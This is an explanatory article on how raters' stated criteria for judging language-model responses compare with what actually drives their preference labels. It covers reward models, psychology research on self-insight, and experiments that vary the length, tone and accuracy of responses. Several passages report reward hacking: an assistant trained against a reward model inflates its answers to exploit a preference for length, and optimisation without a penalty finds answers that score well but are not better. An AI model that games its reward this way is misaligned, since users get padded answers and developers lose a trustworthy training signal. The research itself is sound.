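# What Raters Say They Value and What Drives Their Preference Labels for Language-Model Outputs

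## Preference labels and the criteria raters state

A preference label records which of two or more responses to the same request a person preferred. The responses come from language models, which are programs that generate text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt. The people who compare the responses, called raters, may be paid crowdworkers, subject specialists, or ordinary users who vote on a website. Developers of AI assistants collect tens of thousands of these labels because nobody has a formula for a good answer, but people can often recognise one. The developers then use the labels to train the assistant through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

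Raters usually say that accuracy and helpfulness matter most to them. Researchers who analyse their choices find that they also give weight to length, formatting and confident tone, which raters seldom mention. The size of this difference depends on what one counts as a rater's stated criteria, since the term can refer to several quite different things.

### A rating task from start to finish

In one record from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, a public dataset of 40,476 such comparisons, a user wanted a JavaScript program that scrambles a line of text. It should reverse the order of the words, reverse the letters within each word, and then insert the word's original first letter between each pair of adjacent letters, so that "cat" becomes "tcacc". Response 1, a program with a few sentences around it, did most of this but inserted the first letter of the reversed word, which turns "cat" into "ttatc".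 Response 2 skipped the insertion and would print "tac", but it was longer and included a numbered explanation in five parts under bold headings.

Three raters compared the responses on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). They could not choose a tie, but they could declare both responses invalid. All three preferred Response 1, and each wrote a reason. The rater who gave −1 thought Response 1 needed improvement but came closer to the expected result. The rater who gave −3 wrote that Response 1 had "accurately and thoroughly followed the instruction", and the rater who gave −2 complained that Response 2 had missed part of the request.

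In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sought three to five independent judgments on every pair. They kept the three that agreed best and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded to a whole number. The result, here −2, is the preference label.

The longer and more elaborately formatted response lost. All three reasons concern content, but they vary in quality. On the natural reading of the request, Response 1 did not follow the instruction accurately. In separate feedback on Response 1 alone, one rater caught the mistake, another called the code fully correct, and a third complained that it did not enforce a limit of 20 words, although it does. Raters' judgments of accuracy can differ from what a careful check would find, even though NVIDIA's contractor had recruited these raters for their experience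 in software engineering.

### From labels to an assistant

Developers can't hire people to judge every answer an assistant produces in training, so they use the labels to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single score for a given prompt and response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built one for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the models' outputs. They ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

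The reward model learns from the pairs through a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks A. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, about 0.31 if the rater picked A and about 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, so a label for A pushes the scores further apart, while a label for B pushes them together more strongly because the prediction was worse. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced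 a variant for NVIDIA's previous dataset that multiplies the penalty by the strength of the preference. With this variant, the JavaScript pair, labeled −2, would count twice as much as a pair that raters found only slightly different.

The formula does not include the rater's reason for choosing a response. If raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal responses 60 times in 100, the average penalty is smallest when the longer response scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the shorter one. A reward model trained on enough such pairs will move towards that difference, whatever the raters believe they were rewarding.

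In the last stage, the assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's researchers subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the assistant's word choices depart from those of the model they had trained on the contractors' sample answers. Without a penalty like this, the process tends to find answers that score well but aren't better.

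Training an assistant against a reward model can amplify a modest preference for length in the labels. In the English-language parts of NVIDIA's newer dataset, the preferred responses were on average 9 to 19% longer than the rejected ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained an assistant against a reward model built on those parts, and its answers to a standard set of test questions grew from about 1,800 characters to about 6,900. When they used the multilingual part, where preferred responses were under 4% longer, the length of the answers hardly changed. They suspect that the first assistant had exploited the preference for length in the English data. That assistant's test scores also rose, from 8.3 to 9.2 out of 10, but another language model awarded those scores, so they are weak evidence that human readers would have preferred the longer answers.

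### Guidelines, priorities and rationales

Guideline criteria are the standards that the organisers of a rating task tell raters to apply. NVIDIA's instructions for the newer dataset tell raters to first score each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Raters may use a search engine to check facts but may not consult a chatbot. They should then compare the responses on overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness (which includes doing what the user asked) and then clarity. The verbosity score should in most cases have "no direct impact" on the ranking, since a good answer can be short or long. Raters should instead penalise irrelevant padding under clarity and missing facts under correctness. If the responses tie, they should slightly prefer the shorter one.

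The instructions explain how to weigh errors. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while another names England but gets the date and city right. The rater should choose the first response, even though it has more errors, because the user wanted to know the winner.

NVIDIA treats formatting differently from length. It wants raters to favour a response that paragraphs, lists or tables make more readable, and a major difference in readability and formatting can justify the strongest verdict on the scale. In the 2024 instructions, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had even placed formatting above clarity. A rater who rewards a bulleted list may therefore be doing what the company asked, so an effect of appearance on the labels is not always a lapse.

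Guidelines can also change within a single project. OpenAI had its raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts OpenAI's detailed instructions with the approach of Anthropic's researchers, who in 2022 let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. In Coyne's view, even OpenAI's wording leaves raters unsure whether to apply company policy, their own sense of the words or the standards of the community. That uncertainty may partly explain why raters disagree so often.

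A stated priority is how important a rater says an attribute is in general, usually in answer to a survey question and with no particular response in view. Researchers choose which attributes to list and can leave out relevant ones. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared survey answers with what people reward and found that the feature most strongly associated with the ratings was length, which the researchers had not included in the survey.

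A rationale is the reason a rater gives for one choice, like the three in the JavaScript record. NVIDIA asks raters to write 10 to 50 words, avoid vague statements, and state in the first sentence which response is better and by how much. Because raters have just read the guidelines and the client checks their work, they are likely to use the guidelines' vocabulary. They can still cite a surface feature, which is a property such as length or bold text that can be seen without checking the content. The 2024 instructions include a sample comparison of two correct accounts of photosynthesis. The sample rationale for choosing the longer account is that "the style and formatting of the better response is preferred", along with some additional facts.

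### Measured drivers and the three gaps

A measured driver is a property of responses that researchers have found, by experiment or regression, to shift preference labels. In an experiment, they change one property, hold the others as steady as they can, and check whether judgments change. If they do, that is evidence that the property affects judgments. A regression uses existing labels to estimate how strongly each property is associated with being preferred, and on its own it establishes only an association. The link between length and preference in NVIDIA's data is an association of this kind. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that raters may have thought the longer responses contained more relevant information. To the extent that those responses did contain more, length was a proxy for that information.

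What a driver reveals depends on which statement one sets it against.

If NVIDIA's raters favour the longer of two otherwise equal responses, they depart from a written instruction, but people who do the same when voting on a public website without instructions do not. Whether such a departure is an error depends on the rater's role. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment to new cases, raters who supply evidence about facts or public opinion, and raters who have a kind of authority as representatives of the population. If raters who are meant to extend the designers' judgment reward length against the designers' wishes, they are wrong, and the designers may overrule their labels. For raters who represent the public, a liking for long answers could be a legitimate part of the verdict.

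A rater who says that accuracy matters most but keeps choosing the longer answer may still be describing their general priorities correctly. If both responses in nearly every pair are accurate, accuracy cannot decide between them, so the rater will choose on some lesser consideration, just as a buyer who puts safety first will choose by colour among equally safe cars. A rater who cannot check the facts has to go by how accurate an answer seems, which detail or a confident tone may affect. A fair comparison of labels with stated priorities therefore needs pairs that differ in accuracy and a measure of accuracy that does not come from the rater.

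Finally, the reason a rater gives for a choice may not be what led to it. This is hard to establish in any single case. If a rater writes that Response 1 is more accurate, that may be true even if something else decided the choice. To find out, a researcher would have to present the same pair with the length or formatting altered, or compare rationales and choices across many records. Counting what the rationales mention is easier but gives weaker evidence. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used a language model to search 6,618 rationales for a list of factors, and found remarks on tone, such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness, in only 5.9% of them. Remarks on length and structure, which they counted separately, were more common. The researchers took the low figure for tone as a sign that their guidance to concentrate on substance had worked. It may have, but such guidance could also change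 what raters write without changing their choices.

Many of the best-known studies in this field measure only what drives preference labels. The researchers collect votes or ratings and relate them to features of the responses, but never ask the raters what they value. Such studies can show that bold text wins votes, but not whether the voters would deny caring about it or had been told to ignore it. Showing that people say they value one thing and reward another requires evidence of both, preferably from the same people.

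## How stated weights are compared with weights estimated from judgments

Psychologists were comparing people's stated weights with weights estimated from their judgments decades before anyone rated AI responses. They asked clinicians, stockbrokers and students to judge patients, shares and jobs, each described by a few facts. They estimated how much weight each fact had carried in the judgments, then asked the judges how much weight they thought they had given it, and compared the two. The same method, and the same arguments about what a mismatch means, apply to people who rate AI responses.

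### The lens model

People can rarely observe the quality they want to judge. A clinician cannot see a patient's intelligence, so they infer it from cues such as test scores or a school record. The psychologist Egon Brunswik described such cues as a lens between the judge and the world. Kenneth Hammond, whom *Error Parsing* credits with first applying this lens model, used it to study clinical judgment in 1955. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* applies the model to AI ratings because raters who cannot check the facts in a response are in a similar position.

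In its mathematical form, the model treats both the judgment and the truth as weighted sums of the same cues. If X₁ to X_k are the values of the cues in one case, then

judgment = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + b_kX_k + error

and the truth follows a second equation with its own weights and its own error. The correlation between judgments and truth, r_a, then breaks down as

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

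R_e measures how well the cues predict the truth, and R_s measures how well they predict the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between these two sets of predictions, so it is high when the judge's weights resemble the weights that best predict the truth. C is the correlation between the errors in the two sets of predictions. If C is zero, accuracy is the product of R_e, R_s and G. A judge with perfect weights will then still do badly if the cues are poor evidence or if the judge applies the weights inconsistently.

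*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 such tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. (The article published in 2008 covers 249 tasks.) On average, judgments correlated 0.55 with the truth, G was 0.81 and R_s was 0.80. If the judges had applied their own weights consistently, the correlation would have been about 0.64. These figures measure accuracy and consistency, and although they are sometimes cited in discussions of self-insight, Karelaia and Hogarth did not test whether judges could report their weights.

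Consistency still matters for that test, because an erratic judge has no stable weights to report. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe the squared value of R_s as the share of variation in the judgments that comes from consistent use of the cues, and treat the rest as inconsistency. This may overstate the inconsistency, because some of the rest could come from cues the researcher left out. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave judges the cue values and 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves, which suggests that judges in the second case used information missing from the researchers' equations. Raters who read two pages of free text also have to find the cues themselves.

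### Capturing a judge's policy

Many preference labels have no true answer to compare them with, so only the judge's side of the lens model applies. Estimating how a judge weights the cues is called policy capturing, and the estimated weights are the judge's captured policy. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) gave an early demonstration. Two people judged the intelligence of 100 individuals from nine cues about each. Hoffman used regression to find the weights that best reproduced each judge's ratings, and also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to how important each had been.

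The weighted sum correlated 0.95 with the first judge's ratings and 0.83 with the second's. The first judge was more predictable, but this judge's stated weights were far from the estimated ones on three of the nine cues, while the second judge's agreed closely. Two judges are too few to establish a general rule, but the first is an example of how someone can judge consistently and still describe their policy poorly.

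Hoffman's other example was a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist described his method at length, saying that some scores mattered only at the extremes and that some pairs of scores mattered in combination. Hoffman built a model from this description, and its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum of the eight scores did slightly better, at 0.91. The psychologist had also overstated the importance of the paired scores. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

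Hoffman did not claim that the psychologist was adding up weighted scores in his head. Two different formulas can give identical predictions, so we can't tell from accurate predictions which one a judge is using, if either. Doherty and colleagues likewise say of the hundreds of studies that followed that the models are useful even where they do not match the judges' mental operations. Some judges also do more than add up separate factors. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of shares on 11 factors and found that both made substantial use of factors in combination.

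### How well people know their own weights

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies comparing stated and estimated weights in 1971 and reported "serious discrepancies between subjective and computed relative weights". Their conclusion contributed to a wider doubt about self-report, for which Nisbett and Wilson made the most influential case in 1977. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, reviewed the studies again and concluded that Slovic and Lichtenstein's conclusion was no longer justified, if it ever had been. John and Edwards had a stake in this because they worked on decision aids that depend on people stating their weights, but the numbers they collected are informative whichever side one takes.

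Some comparisons suggest that people have limited insight into how they weigh factors. In a 1972 study by Slovic and two colleagues, brokers and business students each evaluated 64 companies described by eight factors. The correlation between average stated weights and average weights estimated from judgments was 0.79 for the students but only 0.34 for the brokers. Slovic's explanation was that the students had recently learned the steps of evaluating a company, whereas the brokers had long since stopped paying attention to them. In another study, of 14 people rating instructors, the agreement between stated and estimated rankings averaged 0.55 but ranged from −0.13 to 0.84. An average for a group of raters could hide differences just as large.

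Other results favour stated weights. In a field study of job seekers, Huber, Daneshgar and Ford compared how well stated weights and weights estimated by regression from each person's ratings predicted the job that person went on to take. Among 15 people with work experience, the stated weights ranked that job first for 10 and the regression weights for 7. Among 15 without experience, the counts were 8 and 2. The test is noisy because people do not always get the job they want.

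Stated weights can also look more accurate than they are when they predict judgments well, because equal weights may predict them fairly well too. Cook and Stewart asked people to assess applicants for financial aid on three attributes. Stated weights accounted for 74% of the variation in the judgments, the best-fitting weights for 80%, and equal weights for 62%. Stated weights thus captured about two thirds of the possible improvement over equal weights. In a harder task with seven attributes, the three figures were 53%, 66% and 39%, and stated weights captured about half.

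Part of the disagreement between stated and estimated weights comes from the choice of formula. Suppose two cues are unrelated, and a judge's rating rises by 0.6 for each standard deviation increase in the first and by 0.2 for each standard deviation increase in the second. By these slopes, the first cue is three times as important, so a judge who divides 100 points into 75 and 25 has described their policy exactly. Hoffman, however, used relative weights, which divide up the explained variation. For unrelated cues, these weights are proportional to the squares of the slopes, 0.36 and 0.04. The split becomes 90 to 10, and the same judge seems to have overstated the importance of the second cue.

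Brehmer and Qvarnström tested which meaning of importance people have in mind. They told people the relative importance of two cues and then asked them to make judgments. The slopes of the judgments matched the ratio people had been given, but the shares of variation did not. The stated weights of Slovic's two brokers were likewise close to the size of each factor's effect, while the variance shares were more extreme. John and Edwards concluded that several of the reported discrepancies came from comparing judges' statements with the wrong statistic.

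Researchers can also test whether judges recognise their own policies. The researcher estimates several people's policies from their judgments, shows each person the whole set, and asks them to find their own. Reilly and Doherty reported in 1989 that judges could often do so, and they took up the question again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). People may therefore know more about their weights than they can put into numbers. But if only one policy in the set gives the most weight to the cue a judge cares about, the judge can pick it out without knowing anything about the other weights.

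In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to identify their own prescribing policies in sets that also included their colleagues' policies. They recognized the policy they had stated no more reliably than the one derived statistically from their prescribing decisions. If doctors cannot recognize their own statements more reliably than that, a gap between what they say and what they do is weak evidence that they are unaware of how they decide.

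### Four explanations of a mismatch

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a test of self-insight compares two reconstructions of the judge's policy, one inferred from judgments and one elicited from the judge. Either reconstruction can be inaccurate. A difference between a rater's stated and estimated weights has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may apply.

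The rater may lack insight into their own choices. For example, they may believe that length does not affect them but pick the longer of two otherwise equal responses because it is longer. The classic studies assumed this explanation by default, but it is best accepted only after ruling out the alternatives. A researcher would want to show that the rater's weights are stable from one session to the next, and that the mismatch between stated and estimated weights remains when the attributes are measured as the rater understands them.

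Style may also change how accurate a response seems. In that case, the rater chooses by accuracy, as they say, but judges accuracy partly from surface features:

confident tone → response seems more accurate → rater prefers it

Suppose a confident tone raises perceived accuracy by half a point on a five-point scale, and each extra point of perceived accuracy adds 1 to the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. Between two responses that differ only in tone, the rater will then pick the confident one about 62% of the time. The rater correctly reports that perceived accuracy affects their choice, but is unaware that tone affects perceived accuracy. Urging this rater to care more about accuracy would strengthen the effect of tone. If each point of perceived accuracy came to add 2, the rater would pick the confident response 73% of the time. Giving the rater a way to check the facts would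 help.

This path differs from a direct one, in which the rater likes a confident tone for its own sake. An obvious way to tell the two apart is to ask raters how accurate each response seemed. If tone no longer predicts the labels after controlling for perceived accuracy, the indirect path looks likely. But people who like something overall also tend to rate its particular qualities higher. A rater who preferred a response for its tone may therefore call it accurate, which would produce the same statistics even though the preference influenced the accuracy rating and not the reverse.

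An analyst may measure a criterion differently from how the rater understands it. A rater may call a response accurate because it has the important fact right or does what the user asked. An analyst who counts the share of correct statements is measuring something else and may find that it carries little weight. A linear model can also mislead when a rater uses thresholds, for example by ruling out any response with a serious error but hardly caring about smaller ones. If few responses in the data contain a serious error, the model will give errors almost no weight. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) proves that when an analyst wrongly assumes a linear model and some combinations of scores are much more common than others, the estimates can reverse the true order of importance of two criteria. The paper also cites interviews about who should get priority for a kidney,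 in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

Finally, the weights may vary with the request. A rater might pick the longer response 90% of the time when a user wants something explained, but only 30% of the time when the user wants a quick fact. If the analyst pools equal numbers of both, the result is a 60% preference for length, which describes neither kind of choice. A survey that asks how much conciseness matters in general has the same problem, because the answer depends on the request. Estimating the weights separately for each type of request would show the difference, but that takes more judgments than most raters provide.

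Some psychologists now test whether people can report the rule they used to decide, as well as the weights. In the experiments in *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes*, people choose between options, then report the weights they believe they used and whether they followed any of three common shortcuts. The researchers check both reports against models fitted to the choices. This guards against an error in older studies, which could give people low scores for not saying they added up weighted cues when they were actually following some other rule.

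### A rater who puts accuracy first

A rater's labels can seem to contradict what the rater truthfully says. Suppose a rater says that accuracy comes first and compares 100 pairs of responses, where the two responses in each pair differ in length. In 10 pairs, one response is more accurate, and the rater always picks it. In the other 90, the responses are equally accurate, and the rater picks the longer one 63 times (70%). Length is unrelated to accuracy, so the more accurate response is also the longer one in 5 of the 10 pairs.

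An analyst now asks which simple rule best predicts the labels.

| Rule | Correct in the 10 pairs that differ in accuracy | Correct in the other 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer response | 5 | 63 | 68 |
| Pick the more accurate response, guess on ties | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Pick the more accurate response, then the longer | 10 | 63 | 73 |

Length predicts 13 more labels than accuracy does. An analyst who used these totals to measure importance would report that the rater cares more about length, even though the rater chose labels exactly as they said they would.

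The totals depend heavily on which pairs the rater saw. If 50 of the 100 pairs had differed in accuracy and the rater had judged them the same way, accuracy would have predicted 75 of the labels and length 60. Accuracy becomes the better predictor once 29 of the 100 pairs differ in accuracy. Two research groups could therefore reach opposite conclusions about identical raters because one of them used stronger models, which make fewer errors and so produce fewer pairs that differ in accuracy.

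It is also hard to tell from the totals whether a rater is telling the truth. Someone who ignores accuracy and has a 70% chance of picking the longer response in every pair would have totals of 70 for length and 50 for accuracy, close to the truthful rater's 68 and 55. Almost all the evidence that distinguishes the two comes from the five pairs where the more accurate response is shorter. The truthful rater picks the more accurate response in all five, while the other picks it in only one or two.

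How well an attribute such as accuracy predicts a rater's labels depends on how strongly the rater responds to differences in that attribute and how often those differences arise, while a stated priority concerns only the strength of the response. Pairs in which accuracy conflicts with length show that strength best, but even in these pairs the analyst's mistakes count against the rater. If the analyst misidentifies the accurate response in 2 of the 10 pairs, a rater who always picked the accurate response will appear to have failed twice.

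## Experiments that alter the tone, length or accuracy of responses

Experimenters create responses that try to vary one property at a time, to separate properties that usually occur together, such as length and information. This gives causal evidence about what drives raters' preferences only if nothing else that matters to raters changes too. This is hard to do, and much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from what else the researchers changed. The main experiments measured only what affects raters' judgments, not what raters say they value.

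### Refusals and factual errors in overall scores

In 2023, developers commonly treated a single human score as the best measure of a model's quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined which faults such a score reflects. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of these, and the rest were the datasets' reference texts. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition, irrelevant content, or refusal of a reasonable request.

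The researchers then predicted the overall scores from the error marks with a Lasso regression, a method that shrinks all weights and sets the weakest to zero. Each weight is the expected drop in the overall score when that error is present. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and "inconsistency" (misrepresenting information from the user's request) had much smaller weights. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had a weight of zero.

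Those zeros are weak evidence of what raters care about, because the four errors were also the rarest. In its standard form, with the setting that Hosking and colleagues used, the Lasso gives no weight to an error found in 1% of texts unless the error lowers the score by about a full point. This shrinkage can't explain why refusals outweighed factual errors, because refusals were rarer and so the method penalised them more.

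The quality of the error marks is a more serious problem, and false marks distort the estimate much more than missed errors do. Suppose that 20% of texts contain a factual error that lowers their score by one point, but crowdworkers mark errors in only 4% of texts. If every mark is right, the regression still estimates a drop of about 0.83 points. If half the marks are wrong, the estimated drop shrinks to about 0.31.

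As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly called these responses irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although a statement's truth does not depend on the request. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression of a response and then expect a bad one to contain errors. Crowdworkers also agreed least about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94). The low weight on factual errors may therefore partly reflect how unreliably crowdworkers marked them.

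The people who marked errors also gave overall scores, and for almost every kind of error, these scores followed the marks more closely than the scores from people who had never seen the error checklist. A checklist can therefore change what an overall score measures. This matters for rating tasks like NVIDIA's, where raters score several attributes before they state a preference.

### Confident wording

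For their second study, Hosking and colleagues had five models write another 1,500 texts, adding a hidden instruction to most of the requests. The instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality, marked errors, and judged how assertive and complex each text was. Because crowdworkers might miss errors, the researchers also marked a sample of 300 texts for each kind of error themselves.

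| Instruction to the model | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they marked far fewer errors than the researchers did. They marked the fewest in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. They marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in the cautious texts, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in the assertive texts. Asking for complex language had little effect on the errors the crowdworkers marked.

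The right-hand column is based on a small sample. If the researchers divided their 300 texts evenly among the five versions, they marked about 60 of each, and 24.6% is only 14 or 15 texts, too few to show that assertive texts contained more errors than ordinary ones. The researchers also knew which result they were looking for. The difference between the cautious and assertive texts is large enough to take seriously, but the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

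The cautious instruction also changed much more than tone. It told the model to write "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and when a user asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison in the table, but the requests that a cautious model still answered may have been easier. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which probably explains why the researchers found fewer errors in them.

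Across the texts, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Different groups of raters judged these traits and overall quality, so the correlations do not simply reflect one person's general liking for a text. The researchers acknowledge that the direction of the effect remains unclear, since a good answer may also seem more assertive. Refusals, which are unassertive and unhelpful, could also produce part of the correlation between assertiveness and quality.

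These results do not show that anyone's choices contradicted their stated criteria. The people who gave the overall scores could use any standard, including a preference for confident answers, and nobody asked them which one they used. The error marks are more informative because those crowdworkers were specifically told to check facts. They missed errors, and did so more often when the text sounded confident.

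In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of tone and length more directly. They showed people a question, a model's answer and an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In the main experiment, 179 people each judged 40 answers. The explanations varied in stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and in length (long, short or only the statement of confidence), which made nine versions for each question, all with the same answer. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

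More confident wording and longer explanations both made people think the answer was more likely to be right. The evidence for the effect of length was strong, since the data were 25 times more probable if length mattered than if it did not. But longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, people rated the correct one higher 54% of the time when the explanations were long and 57% of the time when they saw only the statement of confidence, compared with 50% for guessing.

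This supports the first step of the indirect path described earlier, in which a confident tone makes a response seem more accurate and the rater then prefers it. It does not test the second step, because nobody chose between responses. Trusting a confident tone is also sensible when the confidence tracks accuracy. In a simulation, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer. People's judgments then distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations.

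Other work suggests that help from a model can leave people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using retrieved passages or a model's explanations had average confidence above 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale, even in the judgments they got wrong.

Tone can also appeal to raters when there are few facts to get wrong. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), people read responses to someone who asked whether they had behaved badly, and preferred versions rewritten to engage more openly with that person's view. When a human had written the original, the estimated preference was 1.00 before controlling for length and 0.99 after, so length does not explain it. The preference was much weaker, at 0.24, when the original came from a model.

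### Planted errors and short answers

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with several minor factual errors, with several major factual errors, with the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English, and with the grammatical mistakes of an intermediate learner. Each version was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers checked all the answers by hand and edited those that did not fit the description.

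The 377 crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons, covering every pair of versions in both orders. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts judged a sample of 200. They needed a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, so their expertise was in reading English, not in the subjects of the questions.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. Ratings start at 1000, and a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, with a tie counted as half a win.

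| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

The crowdworkers rated a long answer with several major errors above a short correct one, while the experts rated the short correct one higher. By the formula, the long answer would win 58% of the time with crowdworkers and 31% with experts.

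Crowdworkers and experts favoured length about equally, but experts penalised errors much more. Based on the ratings, the longer of two correct answers would win 67% of the time with crowdworkers and 68% with experts. Between two long answers, the correct one would beat the one with major errors 59% of the time with crowdworkers and 83% with experts. Crowdworkers therefore gave more weight to 50 extra words than to several major errors, while experts gave much more weight to the errors.

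The crowdworkers may have cared about accuracy but failed to notice the errors. Wu and Aji ran a second version of the task in which people judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Asked only about accuracy, crowdworkers still rated the short correct answers (963) and the short answers with major errors (955) almost the same. The experts did much better on the same question. If people can't tell which answer is accurate, their choices can't show how much they value accuracy.

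Some of the errors were easy to spot. One answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of television, and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. An attentive reader should have found this odd, so it is likely that many crowdworkers were skimming, even though they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Random clicking would have pulled all the ratings towards 1000 and weakened every preference alike. Skimming would weaken the preference for accuracy more than the preference for length, because readers can see which answer is longer without reading closely enough to find the mistakes.

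The experts' ratings call for caution because they rest on as few as 28 comparisons per version and their agreement with the crowdworkers was barely above chance (0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Planting errors also changed the answers' style. The correct answer on stress recommended regular exercise and meditation, while the version with minor errors suggested tennis or a marathon and named a meditation teacher who does not exist. Readers who like specific advice might have preferred the second answer whether or not they noticed its errors.

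*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also reports a modest average preference for accuracy, estimated from users' choices without planting errors. A user with average tastes would choose a response with a perfect accuracy score over one that scored 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time, if the two had the same stylistic features and came from the same model. The researchers estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, while others weigh it far more than average. Wu and Aji's raters may differ in a similar way, which their averages would not show.

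### Rewriting twice

The cautious models' answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment differed in content as well as tone. The same problem arose in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, where one question concerned two carts that collide and stick together. The long explanation meant to express low confidence also wrongly suggested that the carts might move off in different directions. Readers who doubted that answer may have been responding to this error. The shortest versions avoid the problem because "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" differ by only one word.

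Asking a language model to edit an existing response gives more control than asking for a new one, but models tend to make unrequested changes too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a way to correct for these changes and tested it on reward models. To show the problem, they inserted typos only into film reviews that began with a vowel, then tried to measure how much the opening vowel affected a reward model's scores, an effect that should have been close to zero.

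One of these reviews, full of typos, received a score of −7.6. Reber and colleagues told a language model to make it begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but the model also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Anyone who compared these two versions would conclude that an opening vowel lowers a review's score by two points. The researchers then had the model rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. The result still had no typos and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions correctly shows that the opening vowel had no effect.

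In general, let R be the score, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of a response y that add or remove the property. For an original that has the property, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for an original that lacks it, the estimate is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Both formulas subtract the score of a version without the property from the score of a version with it, and neither uses the original's score. The estimate is the average of these differences over all the responses.

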